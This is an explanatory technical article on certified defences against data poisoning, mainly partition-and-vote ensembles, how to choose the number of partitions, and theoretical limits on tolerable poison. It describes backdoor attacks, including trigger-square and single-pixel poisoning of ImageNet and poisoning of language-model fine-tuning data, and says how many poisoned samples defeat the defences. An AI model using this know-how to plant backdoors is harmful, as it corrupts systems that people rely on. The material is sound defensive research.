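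Simple vote counting can greatly understate how many changed examples the ensemble can withstand. In the first worked example, the attacker has to change ten votes. If the defender could prove that changing any model's vote takes at least three changed examples, the attacker would need at least 30 changes, and the certificate would rise from 9 to 29. Such proofs require knowledge of how the base models learn. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* provides them for attacks that change only labels, and finds that the advantage over simple vote counting shrinks as the partitions become smaller.

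The defender cannot compute a better certificate from the votes alone that holds for every possible learner. Some learners change their answer when one training example changes. For example, if a model copies the label of the most similar training image, an attacker can change its answer by inserting a near-copy of the test image with a false label. The defender cannot tell from the votes whether a model is this fragile, so a formula that uses only the votes must cover the case where it is.

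The theorem also assumes that every change reaches a different partition. This makes little difference, even when the attacker does not target particular partitions. Levine and Feizi consider 200 changed labels among 60,000, with 50 labels for each model. If each model drew its labels at random, the changes would reach an average of 15.4% of the models, compared with 16.7% in the worst case under DPA. Nearly all of the slack in the bound comes from assuming that a single example is enough to take over a model.

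Known attacks therefore tend to do less damage than the certificates allow for. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests of practical backdoor attacks on language models, splitting the data and voting cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%, which is better than their certificates guarantee. These results depend on the attacks they tried, and a better attack might come closer to the certified limit.

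## Choosing the number of partitions and measuring the loss of accuracy

The number of partitions, k, affects DPA more than any other setting, and the defender fixes it before training. More partitions mean more votes, so the attacker has to change more of them. But each base model then trains on fewer examples, roughly 1/k of the training set.

Apart from rounding and ties, a certificate is half of k multiplied by the winner's lead as a share of the vote. With 50 models and a lead of 40%, the certificate is 50 × 0.4 / 2 = 10. If the defender doubles k to 100, the certificate rises to 20 if the lead stays at 40%, remains 10 if the lead drops to 20%, and falls to 5 if the lead drops to 10%. A larger k therefore helps only if the lead shrinks by a smaller factor than k grows.

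### Results on three image datasets

Levine and Feizi measured this on their three datasets with Network-in-Network (NIN), a fairly small image classifier from 2013. The table gives their results against attackers who can insert or delete any images they like. The third column is the average number of images each base model trains on, with the number per class in brackets.

| Dataset | k | Images per model | Clean accuracy | Base-model accuracy | Median certified robustness |
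|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 (5) | 95.85% | 76.97% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 (2) | 93.36% | 49.54% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 (100) | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 (20) | 55.65% | 35.17% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 (5) | 44.52% | 23.20% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 (18) | 89.20% | 73.94% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 (9) | 55.90% | 35.64% | 4 |

"None" means that the ensemble misclassifies more than half of the test images even without an attack, so no median exists.

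On MNIST, raising k from 1,200 to 3,000 lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and raises the median certificate from 448 to 509. These medians correspond to leads of 75% and 34% of the vote. Although the lead more than halves, the certificate still grows because there are two and a half times as many models.

On the other two datasets, the larger k is worse on both measures. Going from 50 to 250 partitions on CIFAR-10 cuts the median lead from 36% to 4%. On GTSRB, doubling k cuts it from 80% to 8%. Beyond some number of partitions, adding more reduces both accuracy and the size of the certificate. Levine and Feizi tried no value below 50 on either dataset, so the best k for CIFAR-10 could be below 50 or between 50 and 250.

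Larger ensembles can have a benefit that the median doesn't show. No certificate from k = 50 models can exceed 25, so a defender who has to withstand 30 changes gets no guarantee from them. With 250 models the limit is 125, and some easy images may have certificates above 30 even though the median is 5. The defender should therefore compare ensembles by their certified accuracy at the number of changes they have to withstand.

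The number of images per model is a poor guide to k by itself, because accuracy also depends heavily on the task. The MNIST models with k = 1,200 and the CIFAR-10 models with k = 1,000 each train on about 50 images, but the MNIST models are right 77% of the time and the CIFAR-10 models 23%. Chen and colleagues used the same split as DPA to train 50 NIN models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. This ensemble's certified accuracy is 86.35% at attack size 5 and 82.46% at attack size 10, whereas 50 models on CIFAR-10 reach only 50% at attack size 9.

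The experiments also covered simpler learners on two datasets of about 35,000 records each, one on bank customers and one on the electricity market, both split into 20 partitions. At attack size 1, certified accuracy is similar, at 77.88% for the bank data and 76.81% for the electricity data. At attack size 5, it falls to 38.17% for the bank data but only to 73.62% for the electricity data, where the base models agree far more often.

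### How much accuracy the split costs

Levine and Feizi took their network, NIN, and its training settings from *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018), which reports 92.80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when NIN trains on all 50,000 photographs. DPA's clean accuracy is lower than this by 22.6 percentage points with 50 partitions, 37.2 with 250 and 48.3 with 1,000. Even with 50 partitions, the error rate rises from 7.2% to 29.8%, which is about four times as many errors.

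Levine and Feizi give no such baseline for MNIST or GTSRB. Convolutional networks usually exceed 99% accuracy on MNIST, so the loss there is probably 3 to 4 points with 1,200 partitions and about 6 with 3,000. For GTSRB, a rough comparison is their label-only variant of DPA, which used a different network and features learned from all the photographs. It reached 97.09%, about 8 points more than DPA with 50 partitions and 41 more than DPA with 100.

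Much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 seems to occur because each base model learns visual features from too few images. Gidaris and colleagues trained NIN on subsets of the data and compared it with a network that had first learned features from all the images without their labels. The second network did better whenever there were fewer than 1,000 labelled images per class, and its advantage grew as the labels became scarcer. With just five partitions, each DPA base model would have 1,000 images per class. The label-only variant, which lets all base models share features learned from the whole set, keeps 90.89% accuracy with 50 partitions.

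Splitting can also make a whole kind of data useless. Gosch and colleagues divided the links of Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers that cite one another, among the base models. With more than about 30 partitions, the plain ensemble did worse than a simple model that ignored the links. When they divided the labels instead, accuracy fell to just over 20% with 100 partitions. A defender can check for this problem by comparing the ensemble with a simpler model that doesn't use the data being split.

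### What voting recovers

The ensemble is more accurate than its average member in every row of the first table. The largest gain is on MNIST with 3,000 partitions, where the average member is right half the time and the ensemble is right 93% of the time.

This is possible because the wrong votes are spread over nine digits. Suppose each model gives the right digit with probability 49.54%, its errors are spread evenly over the other digits, and the models err independently. Of 3,000 votes, about 1,486 would then go to the right digit and 168 to each wrong one, which would give a certificate of 659. The actual median certificate, 509, is not far below that.

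The same calculation fails badly for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions. A base accuracy of 23.20% would give about 232 votes to the right class and 85 to each wrong one, so the ensemble would almost always be right and the typical certificate would be 73. The ensemble is right on only 44.52% of the images, because on most of them more models vote for one particular wrong class than for the right one. For instance, many models that have each been trained on only five cats may mistake the same cat for a dog.

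Voting removes errors that depend on which examples a model saw, because other models saw different ones. It doesn't remove errors that nearly every model makes when trained on so little data, and these become more common as partitions shrink. Statisticians who use voting only to improve accuracy therefore prefer large, overlapping samples, and one recommendation is to give each model half of the data. That would be useless for a certificate, because one poisoned example would be in the training data of about half of the models.

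A defender can reduce the shared errors by helping the learner perform well with less data. The traffic-sign photographs in GTSRB vary greatly in lighting, and a small partition may contain no dark examples of some signs. Levine and Feizi tried histogram equalisation, which evens out the brightness levels within each photograph. With 50 partitions, it raised base accuracy from 73.94% to 80.98%, clean accuracy from 89.20% to 91.84% and the median certificate from 20 to 23. The gains were larger with 100 partitions, but 50 remained the better choice. The method processes each image separately, so it passes no information between partitions.

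Another option is to train several models with different seeds on each partition. *Run-Off Election* (2023) tests a version of DPA in which these models are combined into one base model with one vote. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because a poisoned example still affects only one vote, and it reduces the effect of chance in training. However, it multiplies the computation required and adds no new data.

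Uneven partitions also lower accuracy slightly. If a hash spreads examples at random with an average of 50 per partition, partition sizes typically vary by about seven in either direction. Accuracy usually rises steeply with the first examples and then levels off, so losing ten examples lowers a model's accuracy more than gaining ten raises it. In the label-only setting, where partitions can be made equal, using equal partitions instead of hashed ones raised base accuracy on MNIST by about two points.

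### Splitting a million images

Wang and Feizi tested DPA on a much larger dataset, the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet reduced to 64×64 pixels. The task is hard because there are 1,000 classes, many of them closely related. A single large network, a ResNet-50 at twice its standard width, classified 52.53% of the test images correctly. Wang and Feizi compared this network with ensembles of 3 to 16 models, and each ensemble with one model trained on the corresponding fraction of the data.

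Accuracy was also measured by how often the right class appeared among a model's top 100 guesses, which is a much easier task. For this measure, each base model casts 100 votes.

| k | Ensemble, first guess | One model on 1/k of the data, first guess | Ensemble, top 100 | One model on 1/k of the data, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53% | same | 97.03% | same |
| 3 | 35.92% | 32.88% | 92.70% | 90.92% |
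| 4 | 32.06% | 24.02% | 91.95% | 85.71% |
| 7 | 25.96% | 18.56% | 88.72% | 81.20% |
| 9 | 23.57% | 15.40% | 86.85% | 77.33% |
| 16 | 18.29% | 10.93% | 83.17% | 72.27% |

The loss of accuracy is very large for the first guess. Three partitions lose 16.6 points, and three models can never certify a prediction against more than one change. Sixteen partitions lose 34.2 points and can certify a prediction against at most 8 changes. On the easier task, the losses are 4.3 and 13.9 points. Wang and Feizi conclude that DPA may suit large datasets with coarse categories, but that the loss can be unacceptable for fine distinctions.

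The base models in these ensembles are also smaller than the single network, but this accounts for little of the loss. With four partitions, each base model has the standard ResNet-50 width. A single model of that width reaches 50.72% accuracy when trained on all the data, while the ensemble reaches 32.06%. The gap is 18.7 points, compared with 20.5 points when the single network is larger.

### The data-to-complexity ratio

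Wang and Feizi propose a rule for choosing k without training many ensembles. They noticed that accurate ensembles are usually only a little more accurate than their individual members. On the easier task with three partitions, voting adds only 1.8 points. Many weak but diverse models could in theory make an accurate ensemble, but Wang and Feizi advise defenders not to rely on this. They recommend treating the accuracy of one base model as a pessimistic estimate of the ensemble's accuracy.

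The defender finds out how many examples one model needs to come close to the target accuracy, which is called the sample complexity of the task. Dividing the size of the dataset by the sample complexity gives the data-to-complexity ratio, which estimates the largest number of partitions, k, that preserves accuracy. If a model needs 5,000 examples and the defender has 100,000, the ratio is 20.

The table shows how cautious the rule is. For a target of 85% on the easier task, the rule suggests about four partitions, because one model reaches the target with a quarter of the data but not with a seventh. The ensembles stay above 85% with up to nine partitions. On MNIST, the rule would reject 3,000 partitions because the base models are right only half the time, yet the ensemble reaches 93%. The rule works better as a safe starting point than as an upper limit, particularly when there are few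 classes and the models' errors are scattered.

### Training and prediction costs

Training time grows more slowly than the number of partitions, because each example belongs to only one partition and a pass through the data takes about the same computation for 50 models as for one. Each model does add some fixed overhead. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi needed 1.49 minutes per model with 50 partitions and 0.30 minutes with 1,000, so the total rose from about 75 minutes to five hours on one graphics processor. The 3,000 MNIST models would take 13.5 hours on one processor, but the defender can train them in parallel.

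Prediction is more of a problem, because every input has to go through every model. Fifty full-size models require 50 times the computation of one. Wang and Feizi point out that a model trained on little data hardly needs a large network, and suggest dividing the width of each layer by the square root of k. Most of the computation in a network grows with the square of its width. With k = 16, each model has a quarter of the width and needs about a sixteenth of the computation, so all 16 together should need about as much as one full-size model.

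In practice, only training showed the full saving. The single ImageNet network took 5.3 hours to train, while all 16 smaller models together took 2.9 hours. But the smaller models took 119.4 seconds to classify the 50,000 test images, compared with 14.8 seconds for the single network. When the processor handled more images at once, the times were 77.9 and 13.6 seconds. The rule fails for very narrow networks because some layers, such as the final one that chooses among 1,000 classes, need computation that shrinks only in proportion to the width. With fewer classes, narrow networks should save more.

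Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tune a separate language model on each part of the data and report little overhead in training but substantial overhead in generating text. Fine-tuning only part of each model made generation much faster but weakened the certificates.

### Why ensembles resist larger attacks

Wang and Feizi also poisoned the ImageNet data to test attacks larger than the certificates cover. They put a black square on randomly chosen training images and changed the labels to one target class. They then added the square to every test image and counted how many the model assigned to that class. One version used a 16×16 square, which covers a sixteenth of the image, and the other changed a single pixel.

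| Poisoned images | 16×16 square, one model | 16×16 square, 16 models | One pixel, one model | One pixel, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.27% | 22.51% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| 128 | 95.04% | 83.50% | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| 384 | 98.27% | 97.25% | 0.52% | 0.20% |
| 1,281 | 99.49% | 99.00% | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| 3,843 | 99.76% | 99.61% | 80.89% | 2.13% |

About 0.1% of the test images belong to the target class, so figures near that level mean the attack failed. The certificates for 16 models cover at most eight changes, but the ensemble almost completely withstood 1,281 single-pixel poisons.

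Splitting the data weakens the attack even when the percentage of poison stays the same. With 1,281 poisoned images and 16 partitions, each model trains on about 80 of them, which is still 0.1% of its data. A single model trained on the full dataset with 0.1% poison learns the trigger, but the models trained on partitions don't. Wang and Feizi use the term "poisoning overfitting" for this drop in the attack's success when the training set shrinks and the percentage of poison is unchanged. Their explanation is that a network can memorise a small set of poisoned images without learning the general rule that a black pixel indicates the target class. The result fits the finding of Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

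How much protection this gives depends on the attack. The large square is so easy to learn that 384 poisoned images, or 24 per model, were enough to defeat the ensemble. Wang and Feizi warn that attackers could design poisoned images that work in small numbers, which would remove the extra resistance. The ensemble that resisted the single-pixel attack classified only 18% of unpoisoned images correctly.

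An attacker could also need fewer poisoned samples by concentrating them on just over half of the models. Wang and Feizi's hash makes this harder by multiplying each pixel value by a random number, adding the products, and taking the remainder after division by a large prime. An attacker who doesn't know the random numbers can't easily choose which partition a sample goes into. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the random numbers, but resistance to attacks larger than the certificate covers may depend on keeping them secret.

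### A test for mobile networks

Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, chose k by testing DPA against an attack. Their paper concerns open radio access networks, which are mobile networks where operators combine components from different vendors and let learned models manage the radio equipment. Their experiments used CIFAR-10 rather than mobile network data, with a more modern classifier, ResNet-32.

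The researchers poisoned the training set at a rate of 0.2 and tried different numbers of partitions, k. They measured accuracy and targeted misclassification, which is the share of targeted images that a model classifies correctly when trained on clean data but incorrectly when trained on poisoned data. Both fell as k grew. They chose 15 partitions, which kept accuracy at about 80%.

They then kept k at 15 and varied the poisoning rate. Accuracy stayed around 80%. Targeted misclassification was below 1% up to a rate of 0.15, started to climb at 0.2 and reached 28% at 0.4. These results are for one published attack and are far outside the guarantee. With fifteen models, the guarantee covers at most seven changes, while the lowest rate they tested, 0.05, means 2,500 of the 50,000 training images. Since they also chose k using the same attack, a different attack might do better.

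Losada and colleagues also found that an ensemble of 500 models, which was only about 50% accurate, used over 200 watt-hours more electricity than one of 15, an increase of just over 10%. Such a small increase for 33 times as many models fits the earlier point that the total computation for training depends mainly on the amount of data. The poisoning rate had no clear effect on energy use.

### Pretrained models and very small datasets

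A pretrained model already has general features, so adapting one may take far fewer examples than training a base model from scratch. That should allow a larger k for the same accuracy, but the certificate then covers only the data used for adaptation. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates for language models work this way. For an agent that calls software tools, they could rule out specified harmful calls even if an attacker modified up to 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers was considerably more stable than training on people's preferences between answers.

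Splitting the examples makes little sense when there are only a few per class. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) describes an alternative for models such as CLIP, which represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers. The method keeps all the examples together and measures how far a new image is from each one. For every class, it discards the largest and smallest distances, averages the rest and adds a term based on the class name.

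Suppose, leaving out the class name, that the distances to five examples of a class are 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.30. Without the largest and smallest, the average is 0.25. If an attacker replaces one example with anything, the new average still lies between 0.223 (the mean of the three smallest distances) and 0.277 (the mean of the three largest). The prediction is certified if the winning class stays closest however the attacker divides the changes among the classes. Like DPA with a pretrained network, the method assumes that nobody has poisoned the pretrained model.

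Defenders may also need fewer partitions if they can analyse the base models instead of treating them as black boxes. For attacks that only change labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* reports a case in which 10 partitions gave a median certificate up to 26.5% larger than 1,000 did.

### Choosing k from a pilot

A defender can estimate accuracy and certificates by training a few base models for each candidate k. Suppose a company has 60,000 customer messages in six categories, and a model trained on all of them is right 94% of the time. The company will accept accuracy as low as 89%, but wants at least 70% of messages to be both correctly classified and certified against 10 changes.

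Certificates cannot exceed k/2, so the company needs at least 20 partitions, and more if the models disagree. It tries five values of k. For each, it hashes the messages into k partitions exactly as it would for the final ensemble, but trains only ten of the models. It runs these on 2,000 trusted messages kept out of training. For each message, it subtracts the votes for the most popular wrong category from the votes for the right one, and it records the largest lead that at least 70% of the messages reach.

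| k | Messages per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of ten voting | Lead reached by 70% of messages | Estimated certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,000 | 90% | 93% | 8 of 10 votes | 8 |
| 50 | 1,200 | 86% | 91% | 6 of 10 votes | 15 |
| 100 | 600 | 79% | 87% | 4 of 10 votes | 20 |
| 200 | 300 | 66% | 78% | 1 of 10 votes | 10 |
| 400 | 150 | 48% | 62% | none | none |

The last column is k times the lead, divided by two, so for k = 50 it is 50 × 0.6 / 2 = 15. Fifty partitions meet the requirements for both accuracy and certificate size. With 20, the certificates are too small, and with around 100, where certificates peak, accuracy is too low.

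Wang and Feizi's rule alone would have led the company to a different choice. One model needs roughly 2,500 messages to reach 89% accuracy, so the data-to-complexity ratio is 24. With 24 partitions and a lead of just under 80%, the estimated certificate is only 9, and the company might have concluded that it could not meet both of its requirements. The vote of ten models shows that it can use more than 24 partitions.

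Training all 50 pilot models takes less compute than training one model on the full dataset for the same number of epochs, because ten models use half of the data when k is 20, a fifth when k is 50 and less for the larger values. The ten models for k = 50 can also become the first ten of the final ensemble. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the lead, but a lead of 50% would still give a certificate of 12, so there is some room for error. If there were less room, the company should train more pilot models.

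If no value of k had worked, the company could have looked for a learner that needs less data, accepted a smaller certificate or collected more messages. With 120,000 messages, 100 partitions would still give each model 1,200 messages. If the lead stayed at 60%, the estimated certificate would double to 30.

Once all 50 models are trained, the company should compute the actual certificates on a new set of trusted messages, because the first set was used to choose k and may make the results look slightly better than they are. Because all the models share k, a company that suspects that its training data is poisoned should run the pilot on trusted messages of the same kind or fix k in advance.

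## Estimating how much poisoning a training set can bear

A pilot shows how many changes one ensemble can withstand, but not whether another defence, perhaps one without voting, could withstand ten times as many with the same data. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit for every possible defence. They conjectured that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, no defence with N training examples can withstand more than about N/n poisoned ones. For a task that takes 500 examples to learn and a training set of 50,000, the limit would be around 100, up to a constant factor that the conjecture does not specify.

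### The conjecture

Suppose an attacker has poisoned one example in every n. A random sample of n examples then contains one poisoned example on average, and about 63% of such samples contain at least one. Most samples large enough to learn from therefore include poisoned data.

The formal version deals with one input at a time and takes its most probable label as the right answer. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gives the right answer with a fixed probability, say 75%. According to the conjecture, an attacker who knows the clean data distribution can reduce any learner's chance of a right answer to that of a random guess, using on average at most a constant times N/n insertions and deletions.

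A program that always answers "cat" is right about every cat, and poisoning its training set cannot change its answers. To exclude such programs, Wang and colleagues consider only "plausible" learners, which they define separately for each task. In the simplest case, swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training set must also swap the learner's answers.

The limit depends on the input because n does. A handwritten 1 usually takes fewer examples to learn than an 8, which resembles other digits, so the prediction for a 1 should withstand more poisoned examples.

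Under the conjecture, the tolerable amount of poison grows in proportion to the size of the training set. This doesn't contradict the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found, because they attacked ordinary training and the conjecture is about the best possible defence.

### A worked case with ten classes

Wang and colleagues prove matching results for a task they call Bijection Uncovering. For example, suppose a perfect feature extractor has already sorted all images into ten groups, one per class. The learner only has to work out which class name belongs to which group.

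With clean data, one labelled example from the right group is enough for the learner to answer correctly. Without one, it has to guess among the names that aren't in its training data. With ten random examples, the chance of including the right group is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and correct guesses add another 10 points, so n is 10 for an accuracy of 75%. In general, n grows in proportion to the number of classes.

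Suppose the training set has 1,000 examples, about 100 per class. The attacker picks a wrong name that the learner gives for this group at most 10% of the time. Such a name must exist, because the ten names' probabilities add up to 100% and the right name's probability is above 10%. The attacker swaps this name with the right one throughout the training set. A plausible learner's answers swap as well, so it now gives the right name at most 10% of the time.

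The swap relabels about 200 examples. Each relabelling counts as two changes, so the attack size is 400, or four times N/n. With twice as many classes, n would double and the attack would need half as many changes, as the conjecture predicts.

### Memorised records and Gaussian classes

In a second task, Instance Memorization, knowing one input's label doesn't help predict any other's. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs and ten possible labels. A learner needs about 1,280 random examples for a 75% chance of labelling a given input correctly. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 50 show that input. If an attacker deletes those 50, the learner can only guess its label. Here N/n is 50,000/1,280, or about 39, so the attack size of 50 is about 1.3 times N/n.

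Wang and colleagues also study classes whose examples form round Gaussian (bell-curve) clouds, each around its own centre. An input's correct class is the one with the nearest centre. The attacker shifts the examples of the second-nearest class slightly towards the input, until that class's centre becomes the nearest.

The cost depends on how much the shifted cloud overlaps with the original. If the two centres lie at distances d₁ and d₂ from the input, measured in standard deviations, the attacker has to alter a share Δ of the second class's examples, where

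Δ = P( |Z| ≤ (d₂ − d₁)/2 )

and Z is a standard normal variable. With ten equally common classes and a difference of one standard deviation, Δ is 38%, so the attacker alters 3.8% of the training set. With a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, 0.4% is enough. The number of dimensions makes no difference to this cost.

### Where the proofs stop

For the Gaussian task, Wang and colleagues prove that clean learning takes at least on the order of (number of classes)/Δ examples. They present this as a match for the attack, which poisons a share of about Δ/(number of classes). But the conjectured limit follows only if n is also no larger than that order. This holds in the two finite tasks, because memorising is enough. For nearly tied Gaussian centres, n is much larger, because detecting a small difference takes a number of examples proportional to the inverse square of the difference,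 while Δ shrinks only in proportion to the difference.

Noisy labels show the same problem with simpler arithmetic. Suppose 55% of the examples of some input have label 1 and 45% have label 0. A learner needs about 164 examples to identify the more likely label with 90% probability, so with 10,000 examples, N/n is 61. But a simple majority over all 10,000 would favour label 1 by about 5,500 to 4,500, so an attacker would need about 1,000 changes to overturn it, roughly 16 times N/n. If succeeding half the time is enough, the attacker would need about half as many changes on average.

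If only 50.5% of the examples have label 1, n rises to about 16,400. With a million examples, N/n is 61 and the majority leads by 10,000, which is 164 times N/n. This ratio can grow without limit, so no single constant works for all noisy tasks, and the conjecture cannot hold for them as stated. This argument is derived from the definitions and is not a published refutation. It doesn't affect tasks where labels are almost always right, such as the usual image benchmarks. No general proof or refutation appears to have been published since 2022.

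### How close DPA would come to the limit

With n examples in each partition, DPA has N/n base models, so the certificate for a winner with a given lead, as a share of the vote, is about

(lead / 2) × N/n

With a lead of 80%, this is 0.4 × N/n. If the conjecture holds for the task and the base learner is the most data-efficient one, no defence can outperform DPA by more than a constant factor. Wang and Feizi's data-to-complexity rule for choosing the number of partitions is also based on N/n.

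In Levine and Feizi's smallest ensembles for the three image datasets, the median certificate was 0.18 to 0.40 times the number of partitions. This range shows how far those networks' certificates are from N/n, but not how far they are from the best possible defence.

In the ten-class task, if DPA splits the 1,000 examples into 100 partitions of ten, about 75 models vote for the right name and about three for each wrong one, which gives a certificate of 36. A defence that used all the examples at once and chose the best matching of names to groups could withstand just under 200 changes. No plausible learner could do much better, because an attacker can make two names indistinguishable with about 200 changes by assigning them at random to all the examples of both classes. Even with an ideal base learner, DPA therefore certifies less than a fifth of the changes that a defence could withstand.

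With real data, the gap could be larger. Suya and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that n is usually unknown and hard to estimate, and that constants matter a lot in practice. A defender can measure how much data an available network needs, but not how much the best possible learner would need. If a better learner needed only a tenth of the data, the defender's certificates might be a tenth as large as they could be.

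Suya and colleagues also argue that the conjecture may exaggerate the danger from attackers who only want to lower overall accuracy, because these attackers need one set of poisoned examples that works against all test inputs, while the conjecture allows a separate set for each. They note that an improved DPA with 500 partitions has a certified accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-10 at an attack size of 250, or 0.5% of the training set. The best known attack of this kind poisons 3% of the training set and lowers an undefended network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%. The comparison is a little unfair to DPA, since 250 is the k/2 limit for 500 models. A stronger attack may also exist, though Suya and colleagues doubt that one could reduce accuracy to zero by poisoning 0.5% of the training set.

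### Larger certificates from better learners

If DPA is close to optimal, a defender can get larger certificates by finding a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images. They kept Levine and Feizi's network but used AutoAugment, a collection of predefined ways to alter images. They then increased the number of partitions until the base models were about as accurate as before.

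| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Partitions in the original ensembles | 50, 100 and 250 | 50 and 100 |
| Source of the augmentation recipe | CIFAR-10 or ImageNet | SVHN (house numbers) |
| Data needed for the same base accuracy | about 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/3 |
| Attack size withstood at similar certified accuracy | about 2 times larger | more than 3 times larger |

These factors would raise Levine and Feizi's median certificates for 50 partitions from 9 to about 18 on CIFAR-10 and from 20 to more than 60 on GTSRB.

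The experiment supports the practical advice more than the conjecture. The models still agreed enough for the certificates to grow with the number of partitions, but the experiment couldn't rule out a better defence.

Augmentation may not account for all of the improvement either, because the new models also trained with smaller batches (16 images instead of 128), a lower learning rate and more passes through the data (three times as many on CIFAR-10 and five times as many on GTSRB).

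The choice of recipe also affects the guarantee. The CIFAR-10 recipe came from an automated search that used CIFAR-10 images, so poison in those images could in principle have influenced the recipe and, through it, every base model. The ImageNet recipe avoids this problem and gave about the same improvement.

### A rival based on nearest neighbours

A defence that clearly outperformed DPA would be evidence against the conjecture, unless it relied on a more data-efficient learner. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) had described an apparent example. Its defence classifies an image by a vote among the most similar training images, or among all those within a fixed distance. Each inserted image adds only one vote, so when many images vote, the attacker needs many insertions to change the result. On CIFAR-10, the method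 withstood far larger attacks than DPA, but only at low accuracy.

Wang and colleagues attributed the advantage to the method's use of a fixed formula to compare images. The formula summarises the directions of edges in each part of an image, so the method doesn't have to learn visual features from the training set. They gave DPA the same formula. Each base model took a vote among the images in its partition that were within a set distance of the test image, and abstained if there were none. With these base models, DPA's certified accuracy was similar to that of the nearest-neighbour methods.

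This removes the apparent counterexample, but it is one comparison on one dataset. The comparison also shows that the best base learner depends on the accuracy the defender needs, because a fixed formula works with very few images, while a neural network becomes more accurate with more.

### Stable Partition and Vote

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved a limit of much the same form for yes-or-no predictions in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. They assume the attacker knows which input the learner will classify and can replace a fraction η of the training examples. They measure the probability of an error on a random test input when the attacker chooses the most harmful replacements for that input.

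In their results, the difficulty of the task depends on the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that answer yes above some threshold can give any single number either label, but none of them answers yes for 3 and no for 5, so d is 1. Rules that divide a plane with a straight line have a VC dimension of 3.

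Hanneke and colleagues first assume that one rule in the set is exactly right. Their method, Stable Partition and Vote, splits the training set into about 7ηN partitions of about 1/(7η) examples, trains a model on each partition, and takes the majority vote. With 100,000 examples and η = 0.1%, the attacker can replace 100 examples, and the method uses 700 partitions of about 143 examples.

The partitions are consecutive blocks of the file, which is safe here because replacing an example, unlike inserting one, does not move the others. Each replacement therefore affects one model and counts once, whereas DPA counts it twice.

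The proof has three steps.

1. The attacker can reach 100 of the 700 models, or one in seven. If fewer than a sixth of the models were wrong about the input before the attack, fewer than a third are wrong afterwards, and the majority is still right.
2. If a clean model errs with average probability e, the chance that a sixth or more of the models err on the same input is at most 6e. This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average.
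3. A suitable base learner trained on m examples has an average error of at most d/(m + 1). With partitions of 1/(7η) examples, e is at most 7ηd, so the error under attack is at most 42ηd.

For straight lines in a plane and η = 0.1%, the bound is 42 × 0.001 × 3 = 12.6%. The proof doesn't assume that the models err independently, so it is more realistic than calculations that do.

Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. They construct a distribution with one very common input and several rare ones, each with probability η/2. In the example above, a rare input appears about 50 times in the training set. An attacker with 100 replacements can usually relabel every copy of it, so the learner cannot reliably learn the right label. Because the test input is sometimes one of the rare ones, every learner has an error of at least ηd/32 for some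 such distribution, as long as this value is below 1%.

The two bounds differ by a factor of 1,344. For the straight-line rules, they place the best achievable worst-case error between 0.009% and 12.6%. Hanneke and colleagues didn't try to optimise the constants, and they list narrowing the gap as an open problem.

This result nearly proves the N/n rule for yes-or-no tasks. Learning to a fixed accuracy from clean data takes on the order of d examples, and the error under attack stays small as long as the attacker replaces fewer than about N/d examples. But the result averages over test inputs and considers the hardest distribution for a set of rules, whereas the conjecture covers every input and distribution.

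### When no rule is exactly right

Real data rarely follow any rule exactly. If the best rule has an error of OPT without an attack, Stable Partition and Vote has an error of at most C × OPT plus a term of order ηd, where C is a constant greater than 1. Learning theorists would prefer OPT plus a small term, but Hanneke and colleagues prove that no deterministic learner can achieve this under attack, because an attacker can force any such learner to have an error of at least twice OPT.

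In the proof, a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a coin and predicts the next one, which the attacker already knows. A sensible learner predicts heads after all heads and tails after all tails, so for some bias of the coin it predicts heads exactly half the time. At that bias, the attacker can almost always choose the prediction by changing about 315 tosses, so the learner is nearly always wrong. A learner that always guessed the coin's likelier side would be wrong at most half the time.

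A learner can avoid this trap by making random choices. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) suggest taking a random sample of about 1/η tosses and predicting the majority. The sample contains about one altered toss on average, which is usually too few to overturn the majority. For general sets of rules, their learner picks a rule at random, strongly favouring those with few training errors. Its error exceeds OPT by about √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no learner can do substantially better. A version of the learner has the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its random numbers in advance.

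Poisoning reduces accuracy much more in this setting. With d = 3 and η = 0.1%, √(dη) is 5.5%, whereas ηd is 0.3%. More training data doesn't help if the attacker controls the same fraction of it. The constants are again large, so with d = 3 the proved upper bound falls below 100% only when the attacker controls about one example in a million.

### Finite hypothesis spaces

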